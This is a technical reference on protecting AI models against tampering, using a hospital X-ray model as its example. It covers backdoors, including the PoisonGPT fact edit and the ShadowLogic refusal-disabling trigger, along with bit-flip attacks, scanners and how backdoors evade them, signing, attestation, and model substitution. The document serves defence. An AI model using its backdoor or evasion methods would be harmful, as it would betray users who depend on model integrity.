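Some file formats, like the one X-Force Red exploited, store a model as instructions for rebuilding it, and the program that opens the file carries out those instructions. A command added by an attacker therefore runs when the file is opened, before anyone asks the model for a diagnosis. Testing the model's answers would not expose the command, because the answers can stay correct.

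Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats malicious code in a model file as ordinary malware, with malware scanners and established software security practices as the first defence. A scanner can look for commands that a model doesn't need, such as one that opens a network connection. Attackers can disguise commands, so it is safer to open unfamiliar files on an isolated machine and to use a format that stores only numbers, although such a format does not protect against harmful weights.

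### PoisonGPT and the editing of a single fact

*PoisonGPT* (Huynh and Hardouin, 2023) describes a targeted edit to GPT-J-6B, an openly published language model with 6 billion weights. The edited model gave Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but answered other questions normally. Huynh and Hardouin uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from that of the real publisher, EleutherAI.

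They used a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes the weights in one layer of the model. Let k be the list of numbers that represents a subject, such as the first man on the moon, and W the layer's table of weights. The layer computes Wk, which carries what the model associates with that subject. To make the result v* instead, the editor replaces W with

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)uᵀ,

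where u is a list of numbers chosen so that uᵀk = 1. The new table then gives W′k = v*. For another subject q, the result changes by (v* − Wk)(uᵀq), which is zero if uᵀq is zero. ROME chooses u to disturb other associations as little as possible.

For example, suppose W is the single row (3, 5), the moon subject is k = (1, 0) and another subject is q = (0, 1). The layer gives 3 for the moon and 5 for the other subject. To change the moon's result to 7, the editor can use u = (1, 0), which makes the row (7, 5). The layer still gives 5 for the other subject. The calculation takes one step and needs no retraining.

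Huynh and Hardouin compared the two models on ToxiGen, a test of whether a model recognises toxic statements, and found a difference of only 0.1 per cent in accuracy. ToxiGen does not test knowledge of the moon landing, so it was unlikely to reveal the edit. They reported no other benchmark. Their company, Mithril Security, also had an interest in stressing the danger, because it was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from.

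PoisonGPT had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked about the moon landing could notice the false answer. *Concept-ROT* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, later adapted ROME to plant backdoors.

### ShadowLogic and changes to the computation graph

Developers often export a finished model to a format such as ONNX, which stores the model's computation graph so that the model can run on many kinds of machine. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) planted a backdoor by adding operations to this graph, without retraining the model or changing its existing weights.

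The researchers built a backdoor that switches off a language model's refusals. They ran 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests through each model, measured the average difference in its internal activity between the two sets, and used this to calculate an adjustment that suppresses refusals. Operations added to the model check the prompt for a secret word and apply the adjustment only if they find it. The researchers disguised this check as ordinary arithmetic to make it harder to spot.

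In tests on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded on 62 per cent of requests to Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and 70 per cent to Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, both small models, when the backdoor was active. It succeeded on none with the unmodified models. The extra operations increased response time by 1.2 per cent, or about 5 milliseconds, which a user would not notice.

Schulz and colleagues say that ordinary answers looked the same as before, but they give no benchmark scores for those answers. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives further training. They work at HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems.

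A check that covers only the weights would miss this change. A check of the complete exported model, including the graph, would detect it.

### GPUHammer and changes in memory

Computer memory stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as an electric charge in one of many cells arranged in rows. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program activates one row many thousands of times in quick succession, which can make charge leak from a nearby row and flip a bit there. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated this attack on the memory of an NVIDIA GPU.

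They found eight bits they could flip on an A6000, a workstation GPU that some cloud providers also offer. Searching each of the four sections of memory they tested took about 30 hours. They found none on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

One flipped bit can ruin a model because of how computers store weights. The models in the experiment used 16-bit numbers, in which five bits, called the exponent, set the scale. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 typically multiplies a weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768. That value spreads through the later calculations.

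Lin and colleagues tried four of the flips on five image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3. They made up to 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, and reported the worst damage. Two of the flips hit the highest exponent bit and reduced average accuracy from 71.3 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The other two hit less important bits and had almost no effect. On average, eight attempts were enough to reduce a model's accuracy by more than 99 per cent. The attack failed on models with 32-bit weights because none of the flips the researchers had found hit the necessary bit.

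The attacker must share the GPU with the victim and get the victim's weights placed in a vulnerable part of memory. Lin and colleagues also assumed that the GPU's error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit. On the A6000, ECC slowed machine learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent and used 6.5 per cent of the memory. Giving a customer an entire GPU, or a separate section of its memory, also blocks this version of the attack.

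*GPUThor* (2026) reports up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier GPU attacks and calls ECC an insecure defence. ECC still makes the attack harder, but a hospital that rents a shared GPU should no longer rely on it alone.

GPUHammer damages accuracy but does not plant a backdoor, so a hospital would soon notice that its X-ray model was failing. Checking the stored file would not reveal the cause, because the file is still correct. Earlier research on ordinary processors used bit flips to plant backdoors, and Lin and colleagues think attacks using several flips could also work on GPUs.

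### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

A test measures accuracy only on the inputs it contains. Let q be the share of test inputs with the trigger, A₀ the model's accuracy without the trigger and A₁ its accuracy with it. The test score is

A = (1 − q)A₀ + qA₁.

If no test input contains the trigger, q is zero and the score is A₀. Suppose the hospital tests its model on 10,000 scans, none of which has the white square that activates a backdoor. A model that correctly diagnoses 95 per cent of ordinary scans will score 95 per cent, even if it misdiagnoses every scan with the square. If ten scans contained the square, the score would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points, less than the normal variation between two test sets of that size.

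Adding random triggers to the test is unlikely to help, because a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. A practical search has to use some clue that the backdoor leaves in the model.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that an attacker can build a backdoor that no efficient test will find. The paper's first result covers testers who can only submit inputs and see the answers. It uses digital signatures and applies to any model.

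For example, an attacker could add a signature check to the X-ray model. The check reads faint details in each scan as a message and a signature, and reverses the diagnosis if the signature is valid. The attacker has the private key and can add a validly signed message to any scan. Testers without the key cannot forge a valid signature, so they have practically no chance of triggering the backdoor, however many scans they try. The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that testers have limited computing power.

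Someone who can read the model's weights might find the signature check. The second result describes a backdoor that even they may not find, but it applies only to certain methods that learn from random features. These methods process the input with randomly chosen numbers and train the model on the results. The attacker chooses numbers that appear random but contain a backdoor. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from one made with truly random numbers, even given all the weights and training data.

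This second proof doesn't directly cover most modern neural networks, including large language models, because all their layers are trained. The results show that undetectable backdoors are possible, but an attacker who uses a simpler method may leave traces. The results also apply to testers who have only the suspect model. If an attacker replaces a model after the hospital has approved it, the hospital can compare it with the approved copy. If the company that trained the model planted the backdoor, the hospital has no clean copy for comparison.

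*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the same protection is impossible for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned data. Training must be able to learn the trigger rule from the labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples, with and without the trigger, can learn it by running the same training. But obtaining those examples may be the hardest part, and the proof does not cover attackers who edit weights directly.

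### Searching for the trigger

Trigger reconstruction looks for an input that makes the model behave as the attacker intended. For an image classifier, a program can search for a small patch that changes the answer on nearly every image. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) found this approach arguably the most successful in a multi-year research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. One such program, ODSCAN, correctly classified 94 per cent of 594 object-detection models as clean or backdoored, compared with 61 per cent for older methods.

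Clean models can also have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. For example, a model trained on pictures of cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, so a patch of grass could change its answer. A scanner may flag such a model even though nobody tampered with it, but the warning can still help the developer find a real fault.

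Language models have far more possible inputs and outputs. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that they developed at Microsoft. It narrows the search by using the model's memory of its poisoned training examples:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.
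2. It collects pieces of text that recur in the output.
3. It tests each piece as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the answers more predictable and different from usual, and the model processes it largely separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary requests and checks whether any of them changes the answers enough to indicate a backdoor.

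The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because in some models a fragment of it was enough to activate the backdoor. For the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It found 36 of the 41 backdoors (88 per cent) that made a model repeat a fixed phrase, and five of the six that made a model write insecure code. In three of the five fixed-phrase backdoors it missed, the scanner wrongly identified part of the phrase as the trigger.

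It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the published result covers only the test for fixed phrases. Thirteen models are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because even with a true rate of 20 per cent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. One clean model came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually similar.

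The test models may have been easier to scan than a real attacker's. For the fixed-phrase backdoor, half the examples in the final training were poisoned, which probably encouraged memorisation. An attacker who needs only a few hundred poisoned documents among millions might leave less for the scanner to recover. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send questions to a remote service cannot use it.

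### Attackers who try to avoid detection

An attacker who knows how a scanner works can train the backdoor to avoid it. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, but they did not test this. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeats the warning without testing it.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic assumption on a backdoor related to an obsession with Harry Potter. The model freely generated 512 short texts. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated the backdoor. The paper did not test the full scanner, and the backdoor was not designed to evade it, but the result suggests that the scanner may struggle when the trigger is a topic or attitude instead of a fixed string.

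Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers defined by meaning, such as the prompt indicating that the year is 2028. They assumed that the defender already knew what the backdoor did and only had to find what activated it. Their methods worked on simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

A backdoor can be harder to find when its trigger is less reliable, and an attacker who can submit many inputs may accept a trigger that works only half the time. In TrojAI's original test on language models, the triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time, and the best detectors from four teams separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly. Reese and colleagues then tried the detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Performance varied widely, and at worst was roughly as good as guessing. On an earlier set of question-answering models, however, less reliable triggers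 hardly affected detection.

One result is more encouraging for models that process both images and text. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested a defence called CleanSight against three kinds of attacker who knew how it worked, and it still reduced the attacks' success to near zero. CleanSight looks for triggers that draw too much of the model's attention and suppresses them while the model runs. The attackers could not completely hide this excess attention without weakening the backdoor. CleanSight's own developers ran the test, and it provides little evidence about scanners for text-only models.

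### Examining weights and internal activity

Weight analysis is a fast method that looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights without running the model. Reese and colleagues found that it worked best on small models when the tester had similar clean and backdoored models for comparison. In large models, the backdoor's effect on the weights can be too small to stand out. A hospital might use this method on a small X-ray classifier if it had suitable models for comparison.

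Activation analysis examines the numbers a model computes while processing an input. A tester can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether a backdoor is active. In TrojAI's tests on language models, the probes had an average AUC of 0.935. The AUC was 0.998 when the attacker's chosen output came immediately after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. The probes were trained on examples containing the trigger, which a hospital checking an unfamiliar model would not have.

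Some probes may work without such examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites an experiment in which probes trained on general contrasting statements detected backdoor behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. The paper warns that this result may not carry over to other types of model or to backdoors trained to evade the probe. A probe can detect a backdoor only when an input activates the backdoor, so it is more useful for monitoring a model while it runs than for approving it beforehand.

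Researchers can find model activity linked to a trigger without learning how to stop the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a known trigger. Some features of the models' activity identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the switch.

### Comparing a model with a trusted copy

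If the hospital has the version it approved, it can check the deployed model for any difference from that version instead of searching for a trigger. An edit like PoisonGPT's would appear as changed numbers in one layer, and ShadowLogic would appear as extra operations in the graph. Schulz and colleagues recommend that organisations automatically compare each deployed graph with a stored original. To detect a bit flip, the hospital would have to compare the weights in memory with those in the file.

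This works even against a backdoor that no behavioural test can find, but legitimate changes also produce differences. Retraining can change nearly every weight, and converting a model to another format can rearrange its graph. Schulz and colleagues cite a study of ONNX's optimisation program in which accuracy changed for nearly 30 per cent of classification models. A difference in the graph, or even in the answers, is therefore a reason to investigate but not proof of an attack.

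A trusted copy also makes recovery easier. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain of removing a backdoor completely. The hospital can avoid this problem by restoring the approved version, provided that version was clean.

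## Verifying a model before and while it runs

Comparing a deployed model with the approved copy exposes changes that tests of its answers miss, but every server would need a copy it could trust. Model signing lets a server check the model against a short signed list of hashes instead, but this only checks the files at one moment. The hospital needs remote attestation and repeated checks to find out which model a server has loaded and whether anyone changes it later.

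### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which develops security tools and standards for open-source software, publishes a specification called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), who work at Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA, present it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The hospital could use it to sign and check its X-ray model as follows:

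1. The signing software computes a cryptographic hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes each file's path and hash into a list, called the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest, so a single signature covers every file.
4. It records the signature in a public, append-only log.
5. Before loading the model, each server recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. It also checks the signature, the signer's identity and the log entry.

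The hospital can sign with its own private key or with Sigstore, an open-source signing system. OpenSSF keeps the hashing scheme and signature format the same for both. With Sigstore, the engineer logs in through an identity provider, such as the service that manages the hospital's staff accounts. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links a temporary key to the engineer's identity. The software signs with the temporary key and then discards it, so there is no long-lived private key to steal.

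A valid signature shows only that somebody signed the files. The people who published the fake OpenAI "privacy filter" could have signed it under their own names. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of Sigstore's model-signing software, gives an example in which the user specifies the expected signer and the provider that should have confirmed the signer's identity. The same check would expose an attacker who had taken over an abandoned publisher name on Hugging Face, unless the attacker also controlled the old publisher's login.

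The hospital can search the public log for signatures that someone else made in its name. The log shows the signer and the hashes but not the weights. A hospital that doesn't want outsiders to see when it releases a new model can use its own key and keep a private log.

### Why the manifest has to cover more than the weights

The toy model from the start of this reference multiplies the width of a shadow by 2 and raises an alarm if the result is above 10. If the weight and the alarm threshold were stored in separate files, the manifest would list a hash beginning d4735e3a for the weight and one beginning 4a44dc15 for the threshold.

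If an attacker changes the threshold to 15, a 6 mm shadow still gives 12 but no longer raises the alarm. The weight's hash still matches. Only the threshold file's hash changes, to a value beginning e629fa65, so a manifest that omits this file would not reveal the attack.

Real models have several such files. A configuration file may label the first output "clear" and the second "tumour", and swapping the two labels would reverse every diagnosis. A language model also needs a tokeniser, which converts text into numbers for the model. If someone swapped the numbers for "left" and "right", the model would receive "right" when a doctor typed "left". ShadowLogic hid its backdoor in the computation graph. Program code in the folder can also change a scan before it reaches the model.

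Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a manifest that covers all of a model's files and metadata, but developers often sign less. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack through templates, the fixed text that a system wraps around a user's message. Signing only the weights did not protect the model's behaviour, because the attacker could change the template afterwards. Signing and checking the whole model folder would have stopped the attack, but publishers on open model sites rarely do this because they expect users to edit templates and settings.

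The hospital may have good reasons to edit settings, such as adjusting the threshold for its own scanners. It can keep those settings in a separate folder with its own manifest, which a second person approves. The check should also reject any file that isn't listed in a manifest. Otherwise an attacker could leave every signed file alone and add a new one that the program loads automatically.

### Checking the software around a model

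A model can behave differently because the software that runs it has changed, even if its own files have not. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a tool that checks both the model file and the software. When an engineer saves a model from a Python program, the tool records the file's hash, the Python version and the versions of the packages the model depends on. Before another program loads the model, the tool compares this record with the file and the software on the machine.

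Dhekne designed Modelstamp to ignore irrelevant updates. In one of 14 tests, six unrelated packages changed and the tool reported nothing. In another, the same six changed along with scikit-learn, a machine learning package that the model used, and the tool reported only scikit-learn. All 14 tests gave the expected result. They checked whether the tool follows its own rules, so they don't measure how many real problems it would catch.

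A different package version may be harmless, and by default Modelstamp gives a warning and loads the model anyway. It does not load a file with the wrong hash. The hospital could change the setting so that a version mismatch also stops the model from loading, though this would cause some interruptions after routine updates.

Modelstamp would be of limited use for the X-ray model. The nine packages it tracks don't include PyTorch, which many neural networks run on. It also doesn't fully cover GPU drivers or CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs. Because it compares version numbers, it would miss an attacker who altered a package's code but left the number unchanged. Packing the model and all its software into one image and signing a hash of that image would cover more, though the drivers on the server would still need a separate check.

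### Who signs models and who checks them

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a company using OMS. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF says that OMS is also built into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, also used NVIDIA as its example in a March 2026 paper on model signing.

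Fewer organisations seem to check signatures automatically. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) examined how models reach servers run by Kubernetes, a widely used system for starting and managing programs across many machines. In July 2026 it found that publishers had begun to sign models, but that signatures still had to be checked manually when a server downloaded a model. If the hospital's servers skip this check, NVIDIA's signature does not protect the hospital.

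Red Hat sells a product that automates the check. Its Sigstore tool adds a verification step before a program starts, but only if an administrator has labelled the program. If somebody forgets or removes the label, the model runs unchecked. The hospital could avoid this by making the check the default and requiring approval for exceptions.

### Hashing a large model quickly

To hash a model, a computer has to read all of it. Modelstamp took a median of 3.3 seconds to hash a one-gibibyte file (about 1.07 billion bytes). At that speed, a 100-gigabyte model would take about five minutes. A hospital may accept the wait when it installs a new version but be tempted to skip the check whenever a server restarts.

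Two papers from October 2025 propose moving verification to the GPU. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes a model after it is loaded into the GPU's memory. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, gives each block to a different GPU thread, and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. An ordinary hash processes a file from beginning to end, so threads can't share the work this way.

The largest model tested with Sentry was GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights. Hashing it on the CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. Sentry, which hashes on the GPU, was up to 269 times faster. If both figures are for the same hash function, the GPU took about a tenth of a second. Signing took another 9 milliseconds.

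The 269-fold gain was for a formula called SHA3. Many processors have special instructions for the more common SHA-256, so the GPU's advantage for that formula was smaller, between 1.1 and 30 times on the same equipment. The advantage reached 52 times on an A100, a GPU built for data centres.

GPU memory is expensive, so how Sentry reads the weights also matters. A GPU stores a model's layers in scattered places. Copying them into one continuous block before hashing needed 8.6 gigabytes of extra memory for GPT2-XL, as much as the model itself. Hashing each layer in place needed only 54 megabytes and was usually the fastest method.

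Sentry can also check a training dataset while a model learns from it. Training programs shuffle their examples, which would change an ordinary hash. Sentry instead adds up the examples' hashes, because a sum doesn't depend on order, and keeps a separate total for each source. It did this up to 180 times faster than a processor. However, Sentry can compare a total with the signed value only after it has seen every example. By then the model has trained on any altered examples, so the developer has to discard the run if the values don't match.

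Spoczynski and Melara (2025), of Intel Labs, describe a similar system in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. They say it cuts the time to verify a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, but the text gives no measured times. The claim is plausible because moving the model would take about three seconds at the 32 gigabytes a second they quote for the connection between processor and GPU, and a GPU can read its own memory much faster than that.

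Even with GPU hashing, the hospital would still need the full manifest, because Sentry's model hash covers the weights but not the configuration, tokeniser or code. Those files are usually small enough to hash in moments.

### The gap between checking a file and running it

Suppose a server checks the X-ray model at 9:00 and loads it at 9:02. An attacker who overwrites the file at 9:01 gets the server to load an altered model even though the check passed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. The same problem can also arise if the processor checks one copy of the weights and then sends another to the GPU.

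Checking a model's name protects less than checking its contents. Some Kubernetes tools verify the package named in a request to start a program, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery* points out that only a check on the path the data takes can tie the bytes that arrive to the approved hash. Red Hat's tool checks the files themselves, but it finishes before the main program opens them, so the storage must be read-only in between.

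The safest order is to copy the model into memory that nobody else can write to, hash that copy, and then run it. Sentry comes close to this by hashing the weights in the GPU's memory. But Sentry assumes that the attacker acts before loading, so its check would not catch a bit that GPUHammer flipped later.

Developers can easily reopen the gap by accident. Spoczynski and Melara want to eliminate it, but their published PyTorch example reads the file once to hash it and again to load the model, so an attacker could replace the file between the two reads. Their method for models that exceed the GPU's memory has a similar problem. It loads each piece, hashes it, and frees the memory for the next, so the GPU must load the pieces again to run the model. They also describe dividing the model among several GPUs, which avoids the second load.

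### Proving which model is loaded

So far, the server has checked itself, but an intruder who controls it can replace the checking program with one that always reports success. Remote attestation can give the hospital evidence from the hardware instead. The measurement in an attestation report normally identifies a program, so the program that loads the model has to add the model's hash. It copies the model into protected memory, hashes that copy and has the chip include the hash in its signed report. The hospital compares the measurement and the model's hash with its records, and sends scans to the server only if both match.

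The chip's signature identifies the program but only indirectly confirms the model's hash. A faulty program could hash the approved file and run a different one, so someone must review the program's code. If the model runs on a GPU, the protection must cover the GPU too. Spoczynski and Melara list hardware attestation as a future feature of their system because it depends on a secure link between Intel processors and GPUs. An attacker with an attestation key like those taken in the physical attacks described earlier could fake the whole report.

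Common formats for such reports are also at an early stage. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites a draft that an engineer named Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft proposes attestation from a model's training data through to its answers.

An attestation report describes the model as it was when the program hashed it. To detect later changes, the hospital can send a new random number every hour and ask for a new report. The program must then hash the weights in memory again, because the file on disk may still be correct after the copy in memory has changed. An attacker who knows the timetable could swap in an altered model just after one check and restore the original before the next, so it is better to check at random times. Spoczynski and Melara give an example command that checks a running model every 30 seconds.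 If each check took a tenth of a second, the checks would use about 0.3 per cent of the GPU's time.

### Checking a few random layers with AttestLLM

Phones and other small devices may be too slow to hash a whole language model repeatedly. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead checks a random selection of the model's layers. It is meant for a device maker that installs its own model and wants to stop a reseller from replacing it.

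Before sale, the maker adjusts the weights slightly so that each layer carries a watermark, a secret pattern averaging 20 bits. The device stores encrypted copies of some inputs for each layer and of the secret numbers needed to read the pattern. While the model runs, a trusted execution environment chooses several layers at random and copies them into protected memory. It feeds the stored inputs to each layer and decodes the pattern from the output. If a single bit is wrong, the device stops the model.

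In each check, AttestLLM picks k different layers out of n. If an attacker has altered t of them, the chance that the check misses all the altered layers is

C(n − t, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The top line counts the selections that contain only untouched layers. For a model with 32 layers, four of them altered, and a check of four layers, this gives

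C(28, 4) / C(32, 4) = 20,475 / 35,960 ≈ 0.569.

A single check therefore misses the change more than half the time. Each check makes a new random selection, so the chance that ten checks all miss it is 0.569¹⁰, or about 0.0036.

By default, AttestLLM checks the model after every 100 tokens it generates. Detecting an altered model takes an average of 1/(1 − 0.569) ≈ 2.3 checks, or about 230 tokens. The model may have finished a short answer by then.

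The method is weaker against small changes. If the attacker alters only one of the 32 layers, as the edit in PoisonGPT did, a single check misses it with probability 28/32, or 0.875, and ten checks all miss it with probability 0.26. Bringing this below 1 per cent would take 35 checks.

These calculations assume that an altered layer always fails AttestLLM's check. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training four layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on other data, and all four failed. They did not test a precise edit of one fact, which is designed to leave most of a layer's outputs almost unchanged and might also leave all 20 bits intact. A hash of each layer would detect any change to its weights, so hashes are the better choice where the device has time to compute them.

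AttestLLM made each token take about 8 to 9 per cent longer on average. Running the whole model inside the protected environment made each token take roughly six to seven times as long. The watermark had almost no effect on the models' accuracy.

An attacker could also try to show the checker the original layers while running another model. To prevent this, software beneath the operating system watches the memory that holds the running model and blocks it if anything changes. Zhang and colleagues assume that the operating system correctly reports which memory this is. That may be reasonable if the attacker is a reseller who tampers with stored files, but an intruder who has taken over the operating system could falsify the report. AttestLLM could then approve a model that isn't the one answering.

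### Stolen signing keys

A thief who has the hospital's private signing key can sign an altered model, and every server will accept it. The hospital can keep the key in a hardware device that signs files but never releases the key, although an intruder who controls a connected computer may still get the device to sign. Sigstore replaces the long-lived key with temporary ones, but a thief can then sign an altered model with a stolen staff login.

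A public log helps the hospital discover the false signature, but it doesn't prevent either theft. Someone must watch the log, perhaps by having software compare each new entry with the list of approved releases. Once the hospital finds the false signature, it must tell every server to reject the affected key or signature, and it needs a way to reach servers that are often offline, such as portable X-ray machines.

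Shared secret keys are a greater risk. Modelstamp can protect its records with a secret key shared by the person who saves a model and the servers that check it. Anyone who breaks into one server can use the key to approve an altered model for all the others. Dhekne tested this and the forgery passed, as expected. With a digital signature, the servers have only the public key, which can't create new signatures.

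### Rollback to an old version

In a rollback attack, someone replaces the current model with an older version that has a valid signature, such as the hospital's withdrawn version 6. Dhekne also tried this by restoring an old file and its signed record, and Modelstamp accepted both.

A server can block older models by recording the highest version number it has run and rejecting anything lower. If version 8 turns out to be faulty, the hospital can return to version 7 by signing that version's files again as version 9. The version number has to be part of the signed manifest, and the server's record must be stored where an intruder can't reset it.

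A new server has no record, so it needs another way to learn which version is current. The hospital could publish a signed statement every day that names the current version and expires after 24 hours. An attacker could then replay an old statement for at most a day. However, a server without a network connection would stop accepting the model when its last statement expired, so this design would be unsuitable for an ambulance.

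The supply chain guidance of March 2026, published by the Australian government and backed by NCSC-NZ and agencies in several other countries, recommends that organisations keep a registry of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved. This helps against rollback only if the hospital removes withdrawn versions and every server checks the registry before loading a model. The guidance also recommends validating models when they are retrieved and then monitoring their performance. Validating only at retrieval would miss a file that someone later overwrote on the server.

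### Insiders who sign a bad model

If an authorized engineer plants a backdoor in the X-ray model and then signs it, no signature check can catch the backdoor. Attestation would also miss it, because it would only confirm that each server runs the model the engineer signed. Requiring a second signature from someone who did not train the model prevents one person from releasing it alone, but the second signer may also miss the backdoor, since a backdoored model can pass every accuracy test.

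The second signer could repeat the work. The March 2026 guidance suggests reproducible builds, in which the developer supplies the components and instructions so that others can build the same model and compare hashes. This works well for steps such as packaging. It is much harder for training, which Spoczynski and Melara note involves random choices and depends on the hardware. Even without tampering, two runs can end with different weights, and repeating a large run is very expensive. Matching hashes also wouldn't rule out tampering by the engineer if the training data was poisoned, because both runs would use the same data.

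A more practical rule is to let only the hospital's build system sign models, and only when the log has a complete entry for the training run. An engineer would then have to leave traces in records that other people control.

### Fine-tuned and converted models

A signature is valid only for the exact files that were signed. If the hospital trains a vendor's X-ray model further on its own scans, the vendor's signature no longer matches the result, so the hospital has to test and sign the new version itself. The new version's manifest should include the hash of the vendor's original so that an investigator can trace the model back to it.

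Compressing a model to a smaller number format causes the same problem. The publisher may sign the full model while users download a version that somebody else compressed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* calls this a "verifiability gap". The best solution is for publishers to compress the model into the common formats themselves and sign each version. Otherwise, users have to trust whoever did the compression or repeat it themselves.

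Some ways of adapting a model leave the original weights unchanged and add a small file of extra weights, called an adapter. The vendor's signature on the original weights then stays valid. The hospital should still sign the adapter together with the hash of the original weights, because an adapter that is safe with one model may not be safe with another.

Hashing takes a lot of processor time when a model changes often. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that a processor would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 versions of a model averaging 50 gigabytes each. With a Merkle tree, the signer has to rehash only the layer that changed and the values above it in the tree. A server that receives the model from untrusted storage still has to hash every layer, because it can't confirm which layers are unchanged without hashing them.

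The March 2026 guidance suggests pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use to break up malware hidden among its weights. All three change the weights and often reduce performance. The hospital should therefore check the publisher's signature first, then make the change, and test and sign the result. If it also keeps the original files, it can later show what it received and what it changed.

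## Verifying a model behind a remote service

File signatures and hardware reports help a hospital that controls its server or whose provider cooperates. A hospital that sends questions to a language model on another company's computers often has neither control of the server nor the provider's cooperation. It names a model in its request and gets text back. Model substitution occurs when the service answers with a different model from the one the service names.

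A provider can profit by charging for the full model and serving a smaller or compressed one that costs less to run. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, note that a provider may also reroute requests when the requested model is busy. Many customers buy access through a relay, a reseller that forwards requests to several providers, and the relay can also substitute a different model. An intruder who controls the provider's or relay's systems can do the same, and may prefer an altered model to a cheap one.

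Some services appear to substitute models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to offer well-known models. At one of them, answers sold as coming from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed statistically from those of the official models on both mathematics and science tests.

### Updates and rounding can look like substitution

Providers regularly replace a model with a newer version under the same name. An announced update gives the customer no reason to complain, but a comparison with last month's answers will still show a change. If the provider offers fixed versions, the hospital can request one, and it can collect new reference answers after each announced update.

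Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and computers round numbers as they calculate. If a computer keeps only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each addition rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get slightly different results. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

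A single answer that differs from the reference is therefore weak evidence. The hospital has to compare many answers with the reference and check whether they differ by more than randomness and rounding would explain.

### Comparing answers with a reference model

Suppose the hospital asks a trusted copy of a model to pick a number from 1 to 10, and it picks 7 in 60 of 100 attempts, while the remote service picks 7 in 30. If both ran the same model with the same settings, a gap at least this large would arise about once in 50,000 comparisons. If the service had instead picked 7 in 55 attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost half the time.

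Longer answers are harder to compare because they rarely repeat word for word. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, dealt with this by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. Let K(P, Q) be the average number of matches between an answer from the reference P and one from the service Q. The difference between the two is

D = K(P, P) + K(Q, Q) − 2K(P, Q).

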